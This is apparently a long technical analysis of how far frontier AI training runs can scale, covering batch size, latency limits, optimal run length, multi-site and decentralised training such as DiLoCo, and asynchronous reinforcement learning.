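Work from 2026 mostly supports the link between critical batch size and the amount of data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a scaling law in which the relation between batch size and the steps needed to reach a target loss changes with the amount of data but barely with model size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, with only 10.4 billion training tokens, batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens all reached nearly the same loss, so even the largest was below the critical size.

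The choice of optimiser also affects how large a batch is useful. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares AdamW, a common version of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole matrices of parameters together. On two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 72 billion parameters, Muon's results kept improving as the batch grew, while AdamW's did not. Some of the paper's experiments ramp up to batches of 75 million tokens. The mixture-of-experts tests reach about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the largest published estimate for a single run, so the same gain may not hold at the frontier.

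Developers can also finish sooner by training a smaller model on more text. Each step is quicker because each token takes less arithmetic, and the model tolerates larger batches because it sees more data. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, in both time and compute. Developers usually choose this approach, called overtraining, to make a model cheaper to use.

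### Shorter steps

Once the batch is as large as it can usefully be, the remaining option is to spread each step over more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, built a simulator to test how far this can go. For a training run of a given size, it calculates a suitable model shape and batch size, then tries different ways of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The limit of about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP mentioned earlier comes from this work.

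Their imaginary model is a simplified Transformer that keeps the large matrix multiplications and leaves out most of the rest. It follows the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It also assumes that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly over experts, so the results are optimistic. The most important assumptions are batch size and depth, which the basic calculation sets at 4 million tokens and about 100 layers. Both grow slowly and at similar rates as runs get larger, so their ratio stays about the same.

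Utilisation falls because the pieces of work get too small. Under the Chinchilla rule, total compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the arithmetic in one layer for one batch grows much more slowly. To finish a larger run in the same three months, the developer has to split each multiplication into smaller pieces across more chips. Multiplying two square matrices with $d$ rows takes about $2d^3$ operations and moves about $3d^2$ numbers. If $d$ halves, the arithmetic drops to an eighth but the traffic only to a quarter, so a chip spends a larger share of its time moving data. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, memory becomes the bottleneck when the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows and columns. A similar problem affects the links between chips.

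Past this point, more chips still speed up the run, only less efficiently. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate, ten times as many chips would do roughly five times as much work. Delays are harder to get around. However many chips take part, each matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds to start, and so does each message between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the two together at 9 microseconds. A step needs two multiplications in each layer on the way forward and two on the way back, one after another, so it can't take less than

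$$4 \times n_{\text{layer}} \times t_{\text{latency}}$$

With $N$ parameters, 20 tokens per parameter and a batch of $B$ tokens, the run has $20N/B$ steps. If it must finish within a time $t_{\text{train}}$, then

$$N \leq \frac{t_{\text{train}} \times B}{80 \times n_{\text{layer}} \times t_{\text{latency}}}$$

Epoch AI calculates that the largest possible three-month run, with a batch of 4 million tokens and 120 layers, would train a model of about 400 trillion parameters using about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. The run would have 2 billion steps of about 4 milliseconds each, more than a thousand times as fast as Llama 3's. Epoch calls this limit the latency wall because adding chips can't get a run past it.

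Better hardware would move both limits, but the improvements have to happen at the same time. The table gives the size at which a dense, three-month run would fall below 80% of the utilisation a single chip can sustain.

| Hardware | Size of run at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|
| H100s with standard networks | $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | $1 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP |
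| Both | $5 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect at most about a tenfold cut in delays without a new kind of technology. Latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance, according to Epoch.

Changes to training could raise the limit further. The largest possible run grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to depth, so doubling the batch size quadruples it. If the critical batch size grows with data at the rate of 0.47 that the earlier group measured, Epoch calculates that utilisation would stay high until about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, more than a hundred times further than it otherwise would. Bergsma and colleagues' later result supports that rate, but the plateau in the OLMo models is a reason not to extrapolate it too far. An earlier DeepSeek paper found a still faster rate, which would raise the limit to $3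 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Shallower models would also raise the limit, though nobody seems to have properly measured how much performance they would lose.

The 4-million-token batch already looks dated, since DeepSeek-V4's largest batches are about 24 times that size. With everything else in the formula unchanged, batches that large would move the latency wall out by a factor of more than 500 for a dense model. For a mixture of experts that uses only 3% of its parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, the factor is about 17, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the data must keep pace with total parameters. In either case the wall is a long way off. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even $10^{30}$ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 chip rental prices, so money would probably run out before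 training reached the wall.

### DeepSeek-V3 in two minutes?

In June 2026, Nvidia published a table in which 8,192 of its GB300 chips train DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes. This does not show that a run that took 54 days in 2024 now takes two minutes.

The figure comes from the MLPerf Training benchmark. The clock stops when the model reaches a quality target chosen for the test, which takes a tiny fraction of a real pretraining run. The benchmark run used about 276 chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3's full training, including post-training, took 2.788 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey. The GB300 is much faster than DeepSeek's H800, but not ten thousand times faster. Even if all 8,192 chips had run at full 8-bit speed without pausing, they could have done only about 0.15% of the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in that time. Nvidia's figure of 7.07 minutes for Llama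 3.1 405B is also a benchmark time, not the length of a full pretraining run.

A full run couldn't fit into two minutes on any number of these chips. DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 steps would have to take half a millisecond each, but the latency formula gives a minimum of about two milliseconds per step for a model with 60 layers. At that minimum, all the steps together would take less than ten minutes, so for models of today's size, delays between chips don't explain why runs take months. In practice, the minimum length of a run depends on how many chips the developer has and how efficiently they can share a step.

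A small developer can need weeks for a run that a large one could finish in a day. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining took about 23 days on at most 512 A100s. The same work would take 14 hours on 16,384 of those chips at the same efficiency. A frontier developer could train most past models quickly too, but it can get a better model by keeping its chips busy for longer on a larger run, so it has to decide when continuing is no longer worthwhile.

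### Why not train for years?

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date $T$ and has to decide when to start. Starting early leaves more time for training. Starting late means better chips for the same money. If what a dollar buys improves at a continuous rate $g$, then a run that starts at time $S$ gets a total of

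$$F = H_0\, e^{gS}\,(T - S)$$

where $H_0$ is the computing speed a dollar buys at time zero. To find the best starting time, take the derivative with respect to $S$ and set it to zero:

$$H_0\, e^{gS}\,\big[g(T - S) - 1\big] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T - S = \frac{1}{g}$$

So the best length for a run is one divided by the rate of progress, $g$. If $g$ is 1.4 per year, waiting a month to start makes each remaining day of training about 12% more productive. In a four-month run, the lost month is a quarter of the training time, so waiting loses more than it gains. In a 20-month run, it is only 5%, so the developer should have started later. The gain and the loss balance when the run is a little under nine months long.

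Better algorithms give a developer the same reason to wait, since the recipe for a run is largely fixed when it starts. In a more recent calculation, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Continuous rates are the logarithms of these numbers, so

$$L = \frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} = \frac{1}{1.10 + 0.30} \approx 0.715\ \text{years} \approx 8.6\ \text{months}$$

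The 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which could plausibly be anywhere from a twofold to a sixfold improvement per year.

Growing budgets shorten the run further, because a developer that can spend far more next year has another reason to delay starting. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that budgets grew about 2.8-fold per year (a continuous rate of about 1.03). With their other 2022 figures, this growth cut the best run length from 14.6 months to 6.5. Adding the same budget growth to Epoch's newer rates would give about five months.

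But this assumes that the developer can't add chips during a run. Epoch's newer calculation leaves budgets out on the grounds that developers can add chips with some engineering effort. Sevilla and colleagues' own analysis suggests that leaving budgets out goes a little too far. In May 2026 they added a case to their report in which new chips can join during a run, and the best length is then 10.2 months, still well short of 14.6. Chips that join late have to follow the old recipe, so when more of the computing power arrives late, the developer gains more by waiting to start with a better recipe. Using Epoch's newer rates and the 2022 rate of budget growth in the equation for that case gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

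Sevilla and colleagues expect real runs to be shorter than their estimates for other reasons. Progress is uncertain, so it is risky to commit money to one long project. Bugs can force a team to throw away a half-finished run. A developer that rents its chips can wait until close to the deadline and then rent a very large number for a short time.

### Do developers really decide this way?

Frontier runs have been getting longer. Epoch found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 per year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time by training compute. This is slightly slower than the 1.53 given earlier, which covers a longer period and a different set of models. If the trend continues, runs would reach the 8.6-month ceiling in about May 2027, though the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

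Taken literally, that puts a typical frontier run at around seven months in late 2026. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and GPT-4 had much shorter runs of between 54 and 100 days, but all three are from 2024 or earlier. Developers of closed models released in 2026 don't disclose training compute, so the length of those runs can't be calculated from it either. The seven-month figure is therefore an extrapolation that can't be checked against a recent frontier run.

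The model of the best run length has also been tested against 95 past training runs. The longest had lasted six months, so the data fitted all of the model's upper limits except the tightest, 5.4 months. The data gave much less support to the reasoning behind those limits. If developers traded training time against better hardware, they should use recent chips, and longer runs in a given year should tend to use less cost-effective ones. But the average run used a chip that was about two and a half years old, and run length showed no such relationship with chip quality. Researchers asked about their planning said they didn't try to time their runs around hardware progress because it is too hard to predict.

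The test rejected the model, with more than 95% confidence, as a description of how developers have chosen run lengths. There are good reasons for the mismatch. New chips come out every year or two, so a developer that waits another month usually gets the same ones. Chips also keep most of their value when a run ends, because the owner can use them for the next model, but the calculation treats them as having no other use.

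In its reply, Epoch largely conceded the point about motives but defended the upper limit on run length. It said developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. Progress would still limit runs to roughly a year, because a developer that trained for longer would lose to one that started later with better tools. This seems right, since the limit holds even if no developer calculates it, as long as competitors keep improving and can start whenever they like. But the concession makes the exact figure of 8.6 months less meaningful, and a commercial deadline could easily lead to shorter runs than the formula predicts.

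### If progress slowed down

The ceiling on run length would rise if hardware or algorithms improved more slowly. The table uses Epoch's formula, with hardware improvement fixed at 1.35 times per year and only the rate of algorithmic progress varying.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Best length of a run |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 5.7 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months |
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 1.5 times | 17 months |
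| None | 40 months |

Commercial pressure would probably ease at the same time, since models would take longer to look outdated in a slow industry. Epoch regards hardware failures as an engineering problem that sets no fundamental limit on run length, because a run can always continue from a checkpoint.

If a run could last for years, a developer could make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation do about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in three months, slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B needed. In 40 months they would do about $4 \times 10^{26}$, close to the largest published estimate for any single run.

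## Can one run be spread over distant sites or over the internet?

In Meta's design for 100,000 chips, the gradient exchange is the only training traffic that crosses between buildings. So one run can be spread over distant sites if the gradient exchange works over that distance. To extend the distance, engineers can build faster links or change the training method so that replicas exchange data less often.

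*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two cases that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant pools of chips. In decentralised training, a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge. (Epoch AI calls both "decentralized".) A company with a few large sites can pay for its own fibre between them, but volunteers have to use their existing connections, so they depend much more on methods that send less data.

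### Ordinary training, 1,000 kilometres apart

Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 chips in a single data center, then repeated the run with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run was still synchronous and reached over 96% of the original speed, with utilization falling from 51% to 49%.

Nvidia kept tensor, context and expert traffic inside each site and combined the gradients in three stages:

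1. The chips within each site add up their gradients, and each ends up with one finished slice of the site's total.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with its counterpart at the other site, and they add the two together.
3. The chips within each site share the finished slices with one another.

This way, each site sends its total over the long link once per step, however many replicas it holds. For 340 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, that is 680 GB in each direction. The software also cuts the data into chunks and sends them while the chips are still calculating. The 21-millisecond round trip between the sites hardly matters because the exchange happens only once per step.

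Nvidia sells the chips and networks that make this possible, and it doesn't report the link's bandwidth or how long the test ran. The result is about speed, so it provides little evidence on whether such a run would stay stable for months. A frontier run would also use at least ten times as many chips. If the batch stayed the same size, each step would be shorter and exchanging data would take up a larger share of it.

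### What developers have confirmed

Companies have trained several frontier models across more than one data center. Lockwood's *multicluster training* collects what they have said about it. Google trained the first Gemini models across multiple sites, placing one replica of the model on each group of 4,096 TPUs and exchanging gradients synchronously within and across data centers. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. But neither company has published the distances between its sites, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and "multiple data centers" could mean neighbouring buildings.

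SemiAnalysis described three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It expected the four to form a single training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. It based this forecast on construction and fibre work, and Google hasn't confirmed a run there. Microsoft has announced a network that lets customers train across its regions, but the announcement does not show that anyone has done so.

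Meta has given the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 4's training reached more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 32,000 chips Meta gave for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, unless it refers to a different job. About 11% of the traffic crossed between buildings. Ninety-nine percent of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so those messages can't have gone further than about 17 km.

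Meta now wants to link regions more than 200 km apart, because no single location can power as many chips as it plans to use. It has tested this only in simulation and on a small testbed, where engineers use spools of up to 500 km of fibre to imitate distance.

Mixtures of experts are harder to spread out than dense models because the replicas have to exchange gradients for all the parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, so it has about 33 times as much gradient data to send as a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. Li and colleagues therefore find that when a model has many experts, it can be better to split the pipeline across buildings, with some layers in one building and some in another. The buildings then exchange activations, whose size doesn't grow with the number of experts. For dense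 models, Li and colleagues prefer to send gradients between buildings.

They considered only "lossless" methods, which leave the result of training unchanged, because changing the mathematics would make the models harder to tune and debug. This rules out most of the low-communication methods described below, at least for now.

As of November 2026, long-distance networking for AI was "(almost) here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Google had introduced a network that treats a whole campus as one system, while Cisco and Marvell were still developing equipment to connect more distant sites.

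### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines how far a company could take ordinary synchronous training if it built the links for it. The example is a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, which needs more power than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Epoch found 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the country with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. In the scenario, a developer builds a data center near each plant and connects the data centers in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre.

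Ten gigawatts would power about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 30% utilisation, they could do $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the largest published estimate for a single run. Epoch imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The batch size determines how often the sites must communicate. Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues' square-root law, Epoch assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. If communication doesn't overlap with computation, each exchange between sites must finish in about a quarter of a second to add no more than 5% to the length of the run.

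Distance accounts for little of that time, since light needs only 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of fibre. Most of it goes into sending the gradient. With links of 6 petabits ($6 \times 10^{15}$ bits) per second, the exchange takes

$$\frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16\ \text{bits}}{6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits per second}} + 0.024\ \text{s} \approx 0.22\ \text{s}$$

Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computers. Most of the network's cost would be for digging the trenches, and extra fibre in the same trench is cheap.

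The weakest assumption is the batch size. The square-root law comes from small models, and the OLMo experiments found a plateau at about 17 million tokens. Suppose the largest useful batch were 94 million tokens, the most DeepSeek-V4 used. The run would then have 21 million steps of about 0.4 seconds each, and the exchange would take more than half as long as the calculation. Tripling the bandwidth would bring this down to about a fifth and, on Epoch's prices, add only about $300 million, but the smallest site's network ports couldn't support much more than that. Overlapping the exchange with the calculation would help. (A single site would also struggle to keep 3.7 million chips busy with such short steps.)

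Epoch concludes the run is technically feasible but expects companies to build larger single sites first. The data center developer Crusoe, for example, says a site it is building in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Long links between sites can fail and complicate the software, and each site needs its own permits. A single site also lets an AI developer adopt a future training method that needs more communication.

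The main reason to spread a run over several sites is electricity. Utilities hesitate to invest in transmission lines for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch therefore expects single sites to draw up to about a gigawatt, and clusters above 10 gigawatts to be spread over linked sites.

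### DiLoCo

A developer without its own fibre has to send less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe it and its later variants. One round of the original method works as follows:

1. All replicas start from the same shared parameters.
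2. Each replica trains alone on its own data for $H$ steps, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. These are the inner steps.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The difference records how far, and in which direction, the replica has moved.
4. The replicas average their differences. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters.
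5. Every replica takes over the new shared parameters and starts the next round.

With $M$ replicas, the outer update is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{shared}} - \theta_m\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{shared}} \leftarrow \mathrm{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{shared}}, \Delta)$$

For example, a model might have one parameter with a shared value of 10. After 500 inner steps, replica A has lowered its copy to 4 and replica B has lowered its copy to 6. These reductions of 6 and 4 average 5, so plain averaging would set the new shared value to 5. DiLoCo's outer optimiser has momentum, which means it also takes earlier rounds into account. If those rounds also lowered the value, it might set the new value to 4 instead. In the original DiLoCo experiments, this optimiser produced much better models than plain averaging.

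Training could run for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). With one exchange every 500 steps, Llama 3's gradient exchanges over home connections would take about three weeks instead of almost three decades.

But the replicas no longer do the same calculation as in ordinary training. After the first inner step, A and B have different parameters, and each computes its next gradient from its own. The longer they train apart, the more their parameters diverge. How much this harms the finished model has to be tested by experiment. Nvidia's two-site method avoids this problem because it doesn't change the training mathematics.

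DiLoCo also reduces only the total traffic, not the peak, because each replica still has to send its whole difference at once when a round ends, while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) splits the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times, so the traffic is smaller and steadier. The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit and insert the result a few steps later. Epoch AI reports that these changes, combined with 4-bit numbers, lower the bandwidth requirement about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

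### Removing the lockstep

In both versions, the replicas still have to reach each exchange together, so one broken chip can stop all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, lets each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own speed. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared parameters. It does little arithmetic and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

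When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, to report. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. If there is time before the learners need the result, the syncer waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more of them can take part. It then collects the fragment from the learners that reported, computes the outer update and sends out the new version. Each learner overwrites its own copy when the new version arrives and carries on. A learner that has stopped gets a weight of zero, and when it recovers it copies the current state from a healthy one.

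Learners that have done more work count for more. The weight is

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

where both numbers count from the learner's last update of that fragment. A learner that runs at half speed completes half the steps and gets half the weight of a healthy one. A learner that takes all its steps with half-sized batches gets only a quarter, because its average batch was smaller too.

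In one experiment, the grace window prevented most of a large drop in scores on image tasks. Douillard and colleagues ran eight learners on two generations of chips, with the slowest trailing the fastest by 18%, and varied their speeds further. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the window brought the score back to 37.0 without making any learner wait.

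### Simulated failures and real chips

The main result for Decoupled DiLoCo is about reliability and comes from a simulation. The table gives the simulated goodput, the share of machine time spent on useful steps, if each chip fails once a year on average.

| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Ordinary training that continues on fewer chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
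| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27%. The fairer comparison is with the 58%, since Google's Gemini training already continues on fewer chips after a failure.

The simulation also assumes a harsh failure rate. Llama 3's chips averaged almost six years between failures, so 1.2 million chips that reliable would have a failure about as often as 210,000 of Google's simulated ones. Judging by the simulated results for 150,000 and 300,000 chips, goodput would be roughly 80% to 88% for ordinary training that continues on fewer chips, and 96% to 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo. Decoupled DiLoCo would still help, but less than the headline result suggests. Meta's FT-HSDP also limits the damage from a failure, and it keeps the replicas identical.

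Douillard and colleagues trained real but small models on about a thousand chips, shrinking the batches to match the simulated failures. Their results matched those of ordinary training for dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. In the longest test, they trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8% on text tasks with 1.2 million simulated chips failing at the assumed rate, against 70.1% for ordinary training without failures. That run took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the largest published estimate for a single run.

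After light post-training, the results were less even. The Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, while the ordinary model scored 21%. In mathematics they scored 29% and 35%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. Differences this large in both directions suggest that the scores are too noisy to show which training method is better.

Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A full copy of that model in 16-bit numbers is 24 GB, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to send at those speeds, far too long to wait at every step. Douillard reports that the run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation. He doesn't give the number of chips or separate scores for this model, but the run covered real distances without relying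 on dedicated fibre.

The Chinese method DiLoCoX has been tested on a larger model, but under more artificial conditions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, reports that its developers partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model over connections they had throttled to 1 gigabit per second. They report that training was 357 times faster than with ordinary all-reduce on the same slow network. That baseline is weak, because nobody would choose to train such a large model that way.

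### The price of more replicas

Google's results look better than earlier measurements would suggest. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, in which going from one DiLoCo replica to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then

$$\text{compute penalty} \approx 1.5^{\log_8 M}$$

For 10,000 replicas the penalty is about 6, meaning that the run needs six times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

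The two findings may be compatible. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a 1.5-fold cut in compute raises the loss by about 2%, which could easily be hidden by noise in benchmark scores. Douillard and colleagues also changed how the differences are merged, and they report that the gap to ordinary training closes as models grow. If that trend continued, the extrapolation to 10,000 replicas would be too pessimistic.

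A company that can afford fibre has reason to stay with synchronous training even if DiLoCo's penalty is small. By the same formula, using DiLoCo across the 23 sites in the 10-gigawatt scenario would waste almost half the compute. The fibre network would add less than 1% to the construction cost and, on Epoch's assumptions, at most 5% to the length of the run. So DiLoCo makes most sense for an owner that wants to use scattered or older chips, or that loses a lot of time to failures.

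### Training over the internet

A typical home connection uploads at 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take about eight days for each of DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 steps, or 5,000 years in all. Contributors with servers in professional data centers have much faster connections. Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised runs, reports speeds of 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second between scattered sites, compared with up to 800 gigabits per second inside a cluster.

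Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, is the standard example of a run spread over the internet. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, with chips on different continents. The contributors used DiLoCo. Each trained alone for 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then they spent about 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit numbers, so communication took up roughly a sixth of the time.

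INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size, but less so for the compute used to train it. On Epoch's combined measure of capability, it is level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has less than a sixth of the parameters but took a similar amount of compute and was released at around the same time. Kryś and colleagues add that these early projects aimed mainly to prove that such runs were possible.

The projects are also not fully decentralised. A run can be centralised because all updates pass through one server, or because one organisation decides who may join and what each chip does. As of mid-2025, no training system had removed both kinds of centralisation, although several start-ups aimed to.

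### Sending less in each exchange

Engineers can make exchanges smaller as well as rarer. Quantisation means sending each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1's 8-bit numbers needed a quarter of the bandwidth of 32-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers need an eighth. Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection.

Both lose information, so many systems keep track of the error and add it to the next message, a technique called error feedback. Suppose a chip has a change of 0.4 to report in every round but can send only whole numbers. It first sends 0 and keeps 0.4. In the next round it has 0.8, so it sends 1 and keeps −0.2. Over five rounds it sends 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which adds up to the correct total of 2, though some of the information arrives late.

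SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo with quantisation and sparsification. In December 2025, Covenant AI was using it to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit numbers and 25% sparsification would have let INTELLECT-1's network handle a model eight times as large. Under the Chinchilla rule, training such a model would take 64 times the compute, or almost $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used.

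Even with compression, every contributor to a DiLoCo run has to hold a complete replica of the model in memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 1,152 GB, or the memory of 15 H100s. So a contributor needs at least a couple of servers, which excludes almost everyone with a home computer.

Pluralis Research, another start-up, instead splits a model's layers among contributors in a pipeline. This gets easier as models get wider, because the activations passed between layers grow in proportion to the width while the arithmetic grows with its square. Pluralis also compresses the activations up to a hundredfold. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

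### Could a decentralised run catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest frontier runs. Compute for decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while compute for frontier runs was growing about 5-fold per year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around mid-2031.

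Epoch thinks bandwidth probably won't prevent decentralised training, since developers haven't yet combined all the techniques available to them. It is less sure whether decentralised projects can gather enough chips. Enough exist in principle, since the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the time, and the largest data center held less than 2% of them. Many chips stand idle for part of the day, but their owners would have to be willing to lend them.

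Epoch looks at two precedents for how large a decentralised training network could get. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second at its peak. Over 100 days, that would be about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a little less than was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate is generous because it assumes that volunteers' machines would be as efficient at training as at simulating proteins, a comparison Kryś and colleagues warn against. Bitcoin, the other precedent, has about $30 billion of equipment in its network. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a run of about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and the leading decentralised AI start-ups had raised only about $145 million in total by mid-2025.

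From these precedents, Epoch concludes that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the present growth rate could last three to six years. Three to six years looks too long, because at 20-fold growth per year a 50-fold increase takes about 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase about 2.8. If frontier runs stayed on their own trend, they would grow almost a hundredfold in those 2.8 years, so they would still be about 20 times as large as decentralised runs that had achieved the full 5,000-fold increase.

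The correction strengthens Epoch's conclusion that decentralised training won't reach the frontier this decade, because the quality lost by adding replicas would put decentralised runs further behind. The companies with the most chips have little reason to help them catch up, since they can build data centers that use those chips more efficiently.

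## How much of frontier training still needs a synchronised cluster?

Low-communication methods reduce how closely chips must synchronise during pretraining. Two other trends could make large synchronised runs less important even if pretraining doesn't change. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, most of which can run as separate jobs, and the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling.

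### Generate, score, update

In pretraining, a model learns from text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, it has to write the text first. With GRPO, a widely used algorithm, one round goes like this:

1. Copies of the model generate several answers to each of a set of problems.
2. A program scores each answer, for example by checking the result of a calculation or running tests on a piece of code.
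3. The trainer compares each score with the average for the same problem. It then updates the parameters to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.
4. The generating copies receive the new parameters.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are correct. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25 (before any rescaling). If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

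Generation splits into independent jobs because no answer depends on any other. A thousand generators can each write answers without communicating with one another. They only need to receive new parameters occasionally and send back text. Each generator must hold the whole model, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 16-bit numbers would fill the memory of 40 H100s. Those chips need fast links to one another, but they would fit in a single modern rack.

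The update is the part that still needs a synchronised cluster, because it is ordinary training, with the same forward and backward passes and exchange of gradients.

### Why slightly old parameters are good enough

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the update can't start until the last answer is finished, so a few very long answers can leave most of the chips idle. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this problem to long reasoning and tool use. In asynchronous systems, the generators keep producing answers with old parameters while the trainer works.

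Stale gradients harmed asynchronous training in the 2010s. Here, though, the trainer computes gradients from the current parameters, and only the text comes from an earlier version of the model. A correct proof in that text is still correct, and the current version can still learn from it.

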